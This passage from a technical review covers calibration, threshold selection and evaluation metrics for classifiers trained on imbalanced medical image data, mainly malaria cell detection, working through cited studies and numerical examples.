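In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction formula on models trained with SMOTE. Liu measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and observed share of positives across ten bins of predictions grouped by probability. For boosted trees trained on five tabular datasets, the error was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the formula was applied. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to held-out data, cut the error to 0.026, but the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because Liu had to hold back training data for the fit.

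Liu hypothesizes that the formula is inexact here because SMOTE invents new positive examples, which changes what positives look like as well as their share of the data. The formula is exact only if balancing changes the shares of the classes and leaves the examples within each class alone. Another possible cause is that SMOTE hardly moved the probabilities, since the boosted trees' error was 0.082 before SMOTE and only 0.089 after it. In that case, subtracting the full logarithm of the ratio would overshoot, as it would for the intensive-care model.

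On a dataset with 34 positive examples and a class ratio of 70 to 1, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, far more than SMOTE did. Liu attributes this to the training set having only about 50 examples, because a control model trained on an equally small set did just as badly. But the control set was also balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of too little data from the effect of the shift in prevalence.

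### From tables to images

All of these results come from tabular data, and some apply to image networks better than others. Balancing inflates the predicted risk in any classifier that learns probabilities, because the inflation follows from Bayes' rule. The finding that balancing does not improve the ranking is less likely to carry over. Logistic regression has a single best solution and no features to learn, so learning the minority class slowly at first does not affect the final model. In a deep network, balanced training can change which features are learned, and oversampling did improve the AUROC for digits and small photographs.

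Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) provide the best direct evidence on images in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were positive. The predicted risks matched the observed ones when the classes had equal weights. Weights of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1 made the predicted risks too high by close to the expected amounts, and the correction formula realigned them with the observed risks.

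Their setup suited the formula better than most do. Each prediction was the average of 80 networks, and Caplin and colleagues think averaging probably explains the good calibration, since single networks tend to be overconfident. They also stopped training when the validation loss stopped improving, which gave the networks less time to memorize examples and the class weights less time to lose their effect. A single network that has seen the same 200 infected cells 49 times per epoch is more like the intensive-care model, and its developer should not trust the formula without checking it.

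The formula gives the wrong probability when the network is overconfident. In the two-curve example, a typical infected cell has a logit of 2 after balanced training. Subtracting 3.89 gives −1.89, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.13. An overconfident network that triples its logits gives the same cell a logit of 6. Subtracting 3.89 then gives 2.11, or a probability of 0.89. The right correction divides the logit by three before subtracting, and that factor can only be estimated from data.

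### Recalibrating on natural data

Recalibration estimates the correction from labeled cells instead of assuming it. The network stays frozen throughout.

1. Set aside patients who appear in neither the training set nor the final test set. Keep all their cells in the natural proportions, without repeated or altered images.
2. Run the network on these cells and save each logit z.
3. Fit the two numbers a and b in "corrected logit = a + b·z" by minimizing the ordinary, unweighted cross-entropy loss. This method is called Platt scaling.
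4. Compare the result with the formula. After full balancing at 49 to 1, values near a = −3.89 and b = 1 mean that the formula alone would have been enough.
5. Check the corrected probabilities on further patients. The calibration intercept should be near 0 and the slope near 1.

With few infected cells, it is safer to fix b at 1 and fit only a. Even fitting a alone takes a fair number of infected cells. In the ovarian study, whose test set had 140 malignant tumors, the intercepts had a margin of error of about ±0.2, or a factor of 1.2 in the odds. With 20 independent infected cells, the margin would be at least ±0.44, or a factor of 1.5. Isotonic regression can correct more irregular distortions than Platt scaling, but it needs more cases because it has more to estimate.

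The calibration set sometimes has the wrong proportion of infected cells, for example half. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, correct for this by weighting each class in step 3 by its expected share in use divided by its share in the calibration set. If 2% of cells in use are expected to be infected, infected cells get a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 and uninfected cells get 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. In the paper's tests on 30 medical image tasks, with imbalance ratios of up to 10 to 1 in the simulated clinic, the calibration error stayed close to zero. Recalibration cut the cost of errors by an average of 25% compared with using the raw outputs.

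They also found that temperature scaling, probably the most popular method for neural networks, is not enough. It divides every logit by one fitted number, t. A logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever t is, so if a model trained on balanced classes gives a cell a probability of 50%, it stays at 50%. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), on cervical cells, has this problem despite its careful handling of data. It holds back 15% of each training portion for calibration and uses a separate part for testing. But it samples the classes evenly in training and then fits only a temperature, which can correct overconfidence but cannot restore the class shares.

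Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful, since even the program that gives every cell a probability of 2% is perfectly calibrated.

Recalibration also does not find cases that a better threshold would miss. *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification* (Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani, 2022), the published version of the retina and chest X-ray experiment, reports the effect of recalibrating the networks trained on five healthy images for each diseased one. On the retinal images, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.21 to 0.03 and raised accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 74% to 81%. With a tuned threshold, accuracy was 81% with or without recalibration.

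### A threshold from the costs of errors

Once the probabilities are right, the threshold follows from what each error costs. Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Calling a cell infected costs (1 − p) · C_FA on average, because the call is wrong with probability 1 − p. Calling it uninfected costs p · C_miss. The first is cheaper when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

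If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. In the two-curve example, a threshold of 0.1 gives a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 97%. The classifier finds 112 of the 200 infected cells and raises 317 false alarms.

A threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false alarms for each additional infected cell found among those that barely reach the threshold. The average across all flagged cells is much lower, here fewer than three false alarms per infected cell found, because most flagged cells have a probability well above 0.1.

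The cost formula has no separate term for prevalence because p already reflects it. Uncorrected outputs from balanced training don't reflect the natural prevalence, so the formula gives the wrong threshold for them. A threshold of 0.1 on those outputs would find 196 infected cells and raise about 5,300 false alarms. Making the same calls as before requires a threshold of 0.84 on the balanced scale. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 after balanced training is equivalent to using 0.02 on the natural scale, which treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that comes from the make-up of the dataset rather than from the harm of a missed case.

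The hard part is estimating how much worse a missed infection is than a false alarm. Nobody has measured a nine-to-one ratio for malaria, and the right ratio depends on who acts on the result. A false alarm takes a few seconds to dismiss if a microscopist checks each flagged cell, but it gives a patient the wrong drug if the program's answer decides the treatment. People can often agree more easily on a range of plausible ratios than on a single one, and the developer can then check whether the choice of threshold matters much within that range.

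### Minimum sensitivity and F-scores

Two other common rules implicitly assume how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table applies them to the two-curve example, giving a false alarm a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 9.

| Rule | Threshold | Infected cells found (of 200) | False alarms (of 9,800) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 34 | 16 | 1,510 |
| Highest F1 | 0.20 | 80 | 118 | 1,198 |
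| Lowest cost | 0.10 | 112 | 317 | 1,109 |
| Highest F2 | 0.09 | 116 | 354 | 1,110 |
| Sensitivity of 95% | 0.006 | 190 | 3,541 | 3,631 |

When clinicians have specified a minimum sensitivity, the natural rule is to set the threshold to meet it. This requires only the ranking of the cells, not calibrated probabilities. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, used this rule for a program that dismisses clearly healthy mammograms so that radiologists need not read them. They trained on balanced batches, treated the outputs as scores rather than probabilities, and set thresholds that kept 98% or 95% of the cancers above them. On a Canadian dataset, their method could dismiss about 20% of the screening cases at the 98% target and 22% at the 95% target. That dataset has 149 cases with cancer, so the 98% target allows two missed cancers and the 95% target allows seven. Because so few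 patients determine the threshold, a few different ones could move it a long way.

Requiring a minimum sensitivity puts no limit on the number of false alarms. For the two-curve classifier, requiring 95% sensitivity amounts to treating one miss as being as bad as 178 false alarms. When a minimum sensitivity implies a ratio that no clinic would accept, the classifier ranks the cells too poorly for the job, and the developer needs a better one.

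Maximizing the F1 score also sets a relative weight for misses and false alarms. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the number of positive calls and the number of infected cells. If a cell has probability p of being infected, calling it positive adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best F1 score, which *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) derived for calibrated probabilities. In the example, the best F1 is 0.40, so the threshold is 0.20, which weights one miss as heavily as four false alarms.

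How much a miss counts relative to a false alarm depends on the classifier, not on the patient. A much better classifier, with an F1 of 0.9, would get a threshold of 0.45, at which a miss counts only slightly more than a false alarm. Lipton and colleagues point out that a classifier that has learned nothing gets its best F1 by calling everything positive.

The F2 score gives more weight to sensitivity. By the same argument, the threshold that maximizes it is a fifth of the best F2. In the example, this is almost equal to the nine-to-one threshold, but only by coincidence. For a classifier whose best F2 is 0.96, the threshold would be 0.19, which is appropriate when a miss is about four times as bad as a false alarm.

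### A new threshold for malaria cells

Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues tested the F2 rule on blood cells in *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* (August 2026). They trained a small and a larger convolutional network on the NLM set of 27,558 cell images and chose thresholds on validation images. The test set had 2,067 infected and 2,067 uninfected cells.

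| Network | Threshold | Infected cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 144 | 52 |
| Small | 0.245 | 86 | 156 |
| Larger | 0.50 | 177 | 34 |
| Larger | 0.05 | 61 | 173 |

Lowering the larger network's threshold cut its missed cells from 177 to 61 and raised its sensitivity from 91.4% to 97.0%, without retraining. The choice of threshold also changed which network looked better. At the default of 0.5, the smaller network missed fewer cells and was slightly more accurate. A developer who compared the two only at that threshold would have rejected the larger network, even though it ranked cells better (AUROC 0.988 against 0.977).

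We can learn little about class imbalance from this result, because the training classes were equal in size. The log prior odds were therefore 0, so the misses at 0.5 cannot come from the shift that a rare class causes. Poor calibration is a likelier cause. A calibrated network with an F2 of 0.96 would have its best threshold near 0.19, but Dehbi and colleagues selected 0.05, the lowest value they tried, and an even lower one might have scored better. Of the 255 test cells with scores between 0.05 and 0.5, 116 (45%) were infected. In a calibrated network, the share would be that high only if most of those scores were close to 0.5. Dehbi and colleagues did not recalibrate the network, and they warn that the thresholds are specific to this dataset.

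The number of extra false alarms for each additional infected cell found also depends on how common infected cells are. In the test set, where the classes are equal, the new threshold led the larger network to find 116 more infected cells with 139 more false alarms, a little over one per additional cell found. Among 10,000 cells with 200 infected, the same error rates would mean 11 more infected cells found and about 660 more false alarms, or 60 per additional cell found. The share of positive calls that are correct would fall from 53% to 19%. If a missed infected cell counts as nine false alarms, the old threshold would be better for such a smear.

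The count of 61 missed cells is probably too low, because Dehbi and colleagues split the dataset by image rather than by patient. In the 2018 comparison on the same images, splitting by image made the share of missed cells look nearly three times too small. A threshold tuned on patients whose images were also used in training may also be wrong for new patients.

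## Testing sensitivity on rare cases

Once the developer has finalized the network and its threshold, a test on new patients can show how many infected cells the classifier still misses. A test with few infected cells can easily make a weak classifier look good, and some common measures hide missed cases even in a large test.

### Building the test set

A test that can reveal missed cases needs the following:

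- **New patients.** Nobody has used their cells for training, calibration or setting the threshold.
- **Original images only.** Showing 40 infected cells five times each would cut the apparent margin of error by more than half.
- **Another site.** At least one clinic in the test supplied no training images. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* warns that slides can differ substantially even between clinics that nominally follow the same staining protocol.
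- **Independent labels.** Experts label every cell without seeing the classifier's output. If they check only the cells it flags, nobody counts the misses.

The number of patients matters as much as the number of cells. The same paper gives an example of four malaria patients, one with 50,000 parasites per microliter of blood and three with 300 each. An algorithm that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others has a sensitivity of 98% for parasites but 25% for patients. The paper calls this scenario realistic because slides vary so much.

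It also recommends testing programs on the set of 56 slides that WHO designed for evaluating microscopists, which has carefully specified species and parasitemias.

### What 36 out of 40 proves

Suppose a classifier finds 36 of 40 infected cells in the test, a sensitivity of 90%. Another 40 cells would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a measured sensitivity p̂ on n infected cells, Wilson's method gives

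[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a classifier detects 36 out of 40 infected cells, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 77% to 96%. It may therefore miss between 4% and 23% of infected cells.

The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 81% to 99%, which is too optimistic at the lower end. It fails when the classifier finds all 40 cells, because the interval is then 100% to 100%. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the sensitivity for each, also gives this interval. Wilson's method gives 91% to 100% in the same case.

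André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on 12 medical classification tasks and 12 segmentation tasks, with 19 trained models for each. They fitted a distribution to each model's results, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of samples from it and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. Reliable intervals needed from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the measure and the task. Measures that average over classes with equal weight needed more cases than measures that pool all cases.

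These formulas assume independent cells. If the 40 infected cells come from four patients, ten from each, and the correlation within a patient is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 21 independent cells. The interval widens to about 71% to 97%. With more patients, the developer can bootstrap whole patients instead of single cells, which accounts for the correlation.

Published studies often omit confidence intervals. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference, and found that only one reported confidence intervals. According to André and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration requires them from companies seeking approval for AI-based medical devices.

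### How many positives a 90% claim needs

To support a claim that sensitivity is at least 90%, the whole interval should lie at or above 90%. With Wilson's method, this requires

n ≥ 0.346 / (p̂ − 0.9)²

A test with a measured sensitivity of exactly 90% cannot meet this requirement, however large the test is. The smallest test that can meet it has 35 infected cells and no misses. If the measured sensitivity is 95%, the test needs 139 infected cells.

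A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% will score below 95% in about half of all tests, so 139 cells give it only an even chance of passing. The last column of the table gives the number of cells needed for a safer test, calculated with a standard approximation.

| True sensitivity | Positives for an even chance of passing | Positives for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 71 | about 110 |
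| 95% | 139 | about 240 |
| 93% | 385 | about 720 |
| 92% | 865 | about 1,670 |

The audit's example requirement was 90% sensitivity on each parasite stage, so each stage needs its own count of test examples. BBBC041 has 190 schizonts and 156 gametocytes in total, so it could not supply 240 of either, even if the developer used none for training.

Showing that one classifier is better than another can take even more cases. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that the typical difference between methods in classification papers was about 0.01 and that the median test set had 500 images. Supporting a claim that accuracy improved by 0.01 would take at least eight times as many images. For a gain in sensitivity, only positive images count toward the total.

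### Adding positives to the test set

A test set needs 12,000 cells to include 240 infected ones at a prevalence of 2%, and 96,000 at 0.25%. To reduce labeling, a developer can enrich the test set by keeping every infected cell from a large collection of slides but only a random sample of the uninfected ones.

When the share of rare cases in the test set differs from their share in use, sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUROC remain valid. The difference distorts calibration, accuracy, positive predictive value, F1 and other measures that mix the classes, so the developer recomputes these after multiplying the count for each class by its share in use divided by its share in the test set.

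*Efficient deep learning-based approach for malaria detection using red blood cell smears* reports a model that correctly labeled 2,718 uninfected cells and 2,660 of 2,698 parasitized cells, with an accuracy of 97.6%. These figures imply 96 false alarms among 2,814 uninfected cells and an F1 of 0.98. If only 2% of cells were parasitized and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would fall to 0.54. Accuracy would be 96.6%, lower than the 98% from labeling every cell uninfected.

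The method works only if the sampling is random within each class. If the extra infected cells come mainly from severely ill patients, the measured sensitivity may not apply to people with mild infections. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* shows that adding easy uninfected objects, such as dark blobs that hardly resemble parasites, raises the AUROC without improving the algorithm.

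Discarding uninfected cells also makes the false alarm rate less certain. Ten false alarms among 1,000 sampled cells correspond to 98 among 9,800, with a 95% interval of 53 to 179.

### Six measures as prevalence falls

Classifier A from the running example has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%. Two bell curves with means three standard deviations apart reproduce these figures, so we can use them to calculate all the common measures. The table shows the results for the same classifier and threshold as only the prevalence changes.

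| Measure | 50% | 10% | 2% | 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

**Accuracy** rises toward the specificity as infected cells become rarer, so it hides the misses almost completely.

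**Balanced accuracy** does not change with prevalence, but it does not show which kind of error the classifier makes. A classifier with 75% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 87%, the same as one with 99% sensitivity and 75% specificity, although the second raises 25 times as many false alarms.

**F1** falls because false alarms begin to outnumber the infected cells found. It ignores true negatives, and the score alone doesn't show whether misses or false alarms lowered it.

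**The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)** is the correlation between the calls and the true labels. It uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. MCC is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones. A classifier that misses more cases can still have the same MCC if it raises fewer false alarms. At a prevalence of 2%, classifier A has an MCC of 0.67 with 50 misses and 98 false alarms, and a classifier with 100 misses and 11 false alarms has the same MCC.

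AUROC does not change with class balance, but it can be close to 1 even when false alarms far outnumber true findings. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* gives the example of blood with 100 parasites per microliter, or about 50,000 uninfected cells for each infected one. At that ratio, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.999 can produce 50 false alarms per parasite. The paper suggests stretching the leftmost part of the ROC curve to full width. With 49 negatives per positive, this would be the part with false alarm rates up to about 2%.

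**The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** is the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. Researchers usually estimate it with average precision. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.50 is no better than chance when half the cells are infected, but 200 times better when only 0.25% are. Readers therefore need the prevalence of the test set to interpret an AUPRC.

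### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when one class is rare. The usual reason, given in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), is that the false alarm rate divides by all the negatives and so stays low even when there are many false alarms. If classifier A raised 490 false alarms instead of 98, its false alarm rate would rise only from 1% to 5%, but its positive predictive value would fall from 60% to 23%. *VAE-Inf* (2026), citing Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), adds that AUROC may barely change even when a classifier gets much better at finding the minority class. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) chose its classifier by AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare.

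McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that imbalance is the wrong reason to choose either measure. They write the two areas in a similar form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) · average of FPR(t) / q(t)

Both averages are over the infected cells, and t is the score of each one. FPR(t) is the share of uninfected cells that score above t, q(t) is the share of all cells that score above t, and π is the prevalence. Apart from the constant factor 1 − π, the only difference is that AUPRC divides FPR(t) by q(t), which is smallest at the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore gives the most weight to false alarms with very high scores.

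In the running example, swapping an infected cell with an uninfected cell ranked just above it raises the AUROC by 1 / 1,960,000, wherever the swap occurs. The gain in average precision depends on rank. Moving the first infected cell from rank 2 to rank 1 raises average precision by 0.0025, while moving the 190th from rank 1,050 to 1,049 raises it by only 0.0000009. Average precision therefore gives little weight to improvements on the hardest infected cells, which a clinic is most likely to miss.

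Correcting a higher-scoring mistake raises AUPRC more than correcting a lower-scoring one when precision falls steadily down the ranking, as it usually does for a good classifier. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that this is always true, but there are exceptions. If a ranking starts with ten uninfected cells, followed by ten infected, one uninfected and one infected, correcting the lower mistake raises AUPRC more.

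The two measures can disagree about which classifier is better. For example, a classifier C might rank 80% of infected cells above every uninfected cell but score the other 20% no better than chance. The figures below are for a prevalence of 2%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| False alarms when finding 80% of infected cells | about 150 | 0 |
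| False alarms when finding 95% | about 860 | 7,350 |
| Sensitivity at a false alarm rate of 1.9% | 82% | 80% |

A clinic that must find nearly every infected cell needs A, which has the higher AUROC, while a laboratory that wants only positives it can be certain of needs C, which has the higher AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues likewise recommend AUROC for screening, where misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC where false positives matter more, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug experiments. But A and C have almost equal sensitivity at the false alarm rate allowed in the example requirement, and readers cannot tell this from either area.

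McDermott and colleagues also warn that AUPRC can favor groups of patients in which the disease is more common. They simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the change to the ranking that most improved either AUPRC or AUROC. Optimizing for AUPRC mainly helped the higher-prevalence group, and in one version it made the ranking worse for the other group. Optimizing for AUROC helped both about equally. On four real tabular datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. With blood smears, AUPRC could similarly favor heavily infected patients if a developer pools their cells with those of lightly infected patients.

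A search of more than 1.5 million papers, done with the help of a language model, found 424 that called AUPRC better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

The dispute over AUROC and AUPRC matters only for imperfect rankings. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the fewest false alarms at every sensitivity, so it maximizes both metrics. For real classifiers, McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC. Their case for AUROC in screening is weaker, because AUROC also increases with improvements at false alarm rates that no clinic would accept. Sensitivity at the tolerable false alarm rate is a better basis for choosing a malaria classifier than either metric.

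### Current recommendations

*Metrics reloaded*, produced by a consortium of more than 70 experts, recommends AUROC as the default measure across thresholds for classifying images. It adds that average precision can be more suitable under "high class balance" (probably a slip for imbalance) because it takes predictive values into account. It also recommends a measure at a fixed threshold, separate results for each class and confidence intervals for everything. One option is to report specificity at a required sensitivity, such as 95%, with the threshold set on separate data.

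Specificity and AUROC are undefined for programs that search whole microscope images for parasites, because any empty spot in an image could count as a negative and there is no fixed list of them. For these programs, the consortium instead recommends average precision or a free-response ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the number of false alarms per image. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* recommends counting false alarms per microliter of blood rather than per image, because an image has no fixed clinical meaning.

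More recently, André and colleagues found that the "basic" version was usually the least reliable of the bootstrap methods for calculating intervals.

### A malaria classifier with 99.8% accuracy

Davidson, Andradi-Brown and colleagues (2021) reported an accuracy of 99.8% and an AUROC of 0.979 in *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears*. They also reported a sensitivity of 99.5%, which means the classifier missed about 0.5% of infected cells. Accuracy alone could not have shown this, because infected cells were rare. The specificity was 99.8% and the F1 was 0.976.

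The share of infected cells, π, follows from the definition of F1:

0.976 = 2 · 0.995π / [2 · 0.995π + 0.005π + 0.002(1 − π)]

This gives π = 4.4%, or about 3% to 5% allowing for rounding. The test included about 8,900 cells, so roughly 390 were infected. The classifier missed about two of them and raised about 17 false alarms. A later experiment in the paper, on parasite stages, used 356 infected test cells after excluding doubtful and multiple infections, which fits this estimate.

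A program that called every cell uninfected would have been about 96% accurate, so the 99.8% accuracy shows that the classifier can tell infected cells from uninfected ones. If the cells are independent, the 95% interval for sensitivity is about 98% to 99.9%.

The AUROC of 0.979 is too low to come from the same scores on the same cells as the other figures. At one threshold, the classifier finds 99.5% of infected cells with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Even if it found no infected cells at any lower false alarm rate, the area under the curve would be at least 0.995 × 0.998 = 0.993. The AUROC may come from different cells or scores, or it may be an error.

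The test is stronger because the researchers balanced the classes only in training and took all the test images from a research center that supplied no training data. But they counted only cells on which all the annotators agreed. This excluded about 90 cells, which is only 1% of the total but a lot compared with the 390 infected ones. If 40 of the excluded cells were infected and the classifier missed them all, sensitivity would drop to 90%. The true effect is probably smaller, since the classifier tended to call disputed cells infected.

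The parasites also came from laboratory cultures with a parasitemia of around 5%, and the smears generally contained no white blood cells. The result is good evidence that the program can count parasites in cultures from another laboratory, but it does not measure how many malaria patients the program would miss.

### What a report should contain

To judge a classifier's performance on rare cases, a reader needs at least the following:

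1. The numbers of positive and negative cases, patients and sites in the test, with separate counts for each rare form of the disease.
2. How the researchers chose the test cases, including any enrichment and the number of cases they excluded as doubtful.
3. The threshold, and the data they used to set it.
4. The four counts of the confusion matrix at that threshold.
5. Sensitivity and specificity with 95% intervals that allow for several images per patient, and the sensitivity for each rare form and each site.
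6. The ROC curve, or the sensitivity at a stated false alarm rate.
7. The prevalence behind every accuracy, predictive value, F1, MCC or AUPRC.

The abstract of *Deep Learning for Smartphone-Based Malaria Parasite Detection in Thick Blood Smears* reports a sensitivity of 92.6% ± 1.3%, a specificity of 94.3% ± 1.3% and a precision of 94.3%, with 150 patients split into five folds. Together, these figures imply a test with equal numbers of parasite and background patches. The abstract doesn't state this, and a reader could easily mistake the precision for the share of positive calls that would be correct on a real smear.

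The main result for classifier A would read, "The classifier found 150 of 200 infected cells (75%, 95% interval 69% to 80%) and wrongly flagged 98 of 9,800 uninfected cells (1.0%, 0.8% to 1.2%)." These intervals assume that the cells are independent.

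## Judging reliability in diagnostic use

A clinician who receives a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have malaria. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, calculated per patient, not per cell. Sensitivity and specificity in this section are also per patient unless marked "per cell".

### What a positive result means

Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The table shows what happens when it tests 10,000 patients.

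| Prevalence | Infected | Found | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% |

A positive result from the same program means near certainty in the first row and a one-in-twelve chance of malaria in the last.

The negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are correct, rises as the disease gets rarer. It is 90% in the first row and 99.8% in the second. The second figure is only 1.8 percentage points above the 98% that a program would reach by calling everyone uninfected.

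A high negative predictive value can be misleading, as a trial among blood donors in Accra, Ghana, shows. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) Screener Application* (Appiah, Osei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a phone app that looks for malaria parasites through a microscope's eyepiece. The reference test, PCR, detects the parasite's DNA. It found malaria in 18 of 300 donors (6.0%). The app flagged 118 donors, only 7 of whom were infected. Its positive predictive value was 5.9%, so a flagged donor was no more likely to have malaria than any other donor. Its negative predictive value was 94%, the same as the share of all donors who were uninfected.

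The app's main fault was that it flagged infected and uninfected donors at the same rate, 39%, so it would have been useless at any prevalence. Low prevalence made the false alarms more numerous. The paper's abstract reports 11 missed infections and its results table reports 9, but this makes little difference. A rapid test, which detects parasite proteins in a drop of blood, found 8 of the 18 infections with no false alarms. If the blood bank had relied on the app, it would have discarded 111 healthy donations, 37% of all donations, and transfused most of the infected ones.

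Appiah and colleagues suspect that the donors, who had no symptoms, carried too few parasites for the app to detect. But they also report that most of the missed infections had 1,000 to 2,000 parasites per microliter of blood, which microscopists should have little trouble detecting. They used the app's default sensitivity setting throughout, so nobody knows how it would have performed at a different setting.

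### When the prevalence changes

Malaria prevalence varies by season and district, so it normally differs between the developer's data and the place of use. This difference is called prevalence shift. If only the shares of infected and uninfected patients change, a fixed threshold keeps its sensitivity and specificity, but a score at the threshold corresponds to a different probability of infection.

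A malaria program calibrated for a prevalence of 2% might use a threshold of 0.1 because a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At a clinic where 0.5% of patients are infected, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of 2.7%, so the clinic accepts up to 37 false alarms, rather than nine, for each additional infected patient it detects. Where 10% are infected, the same score corresponds to 38%, so the program dismisses patients who have a one-in-three chance of malaria. Correcting the scores for the new prevalence solves this, but requires knowing that prevalence.

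In their 30 medical image tasks, Godau and colleagues found that ignoring prevalence shift can badly damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance. The later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that the prevalence at a new site can be estimated reliably from the data there. Its workflow uses that estimate to adjust the classifier and needs no new labels.

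The simplest estimate of this kind uses the share of patients whom the program flags. If q is that share, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, then

prevalence = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the program from the first table, a clinic where 9% of patients are flagged would estimate a prevalence of (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 4.7%. This estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. If a different stain has raised f to 8%, the true prevalence is only 1.2%. Flag counts alone can't distinguish more malaria from dirtier slides, so the clinic also needs some patients known to be uninfected.

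### From infected cells to an infected patient

A program that classifies single cells needs a second rule to turn the cell results into a diagnosis. The usual rule is to count the flagged cells and diagnose the patient as infected if the count reaches a cutoff.

At a parasitemia of 0.1%, a sample of 5,000 red cells contains 5 infected ones on average. A network with a per-cell sensitivity of 95% finds about 4.75 of them. If it also flags 0.5% of uninfected cells, it adds about 25 false detections, for a total of about 30. An uninfected patient's sample also has about 25 false detections, give or take about 5 by chance. To keep 98% of uninfected patients below the cutoff, the developer has to set it at 36 flagged cells. Only about one in seven infected patients at this parasitemia reaches that cutoff.

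The table compares this network with three others. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events. Each cutoff gives a specificity of about 98%.

| Sensitivity per cell | False alarms per uninfected cell | Average count, uninfected patient | Average count, infected patient | Cutoff | Infected patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5% | 25 | 30 | 36 | 15% |
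| 100% | 0.5% | 25 | 30 | 36 | 16% |
| 95% | 0.02% | 1 | 5.7 | 4 | 82% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 1 | 4.5 | 4 | 66% |

Perfect sensitivity per cell raises the share of infected patients found by one percentage point, while cutting the false alarms to 0.02% raises it to about four in five. The network in the last row misses six times as many infected cells as the first network but finds more than four times as many infected patients. Lowering the threshold for calling a cell infected, the standard remedy for missed cells, can therefore make a program miss more patients.

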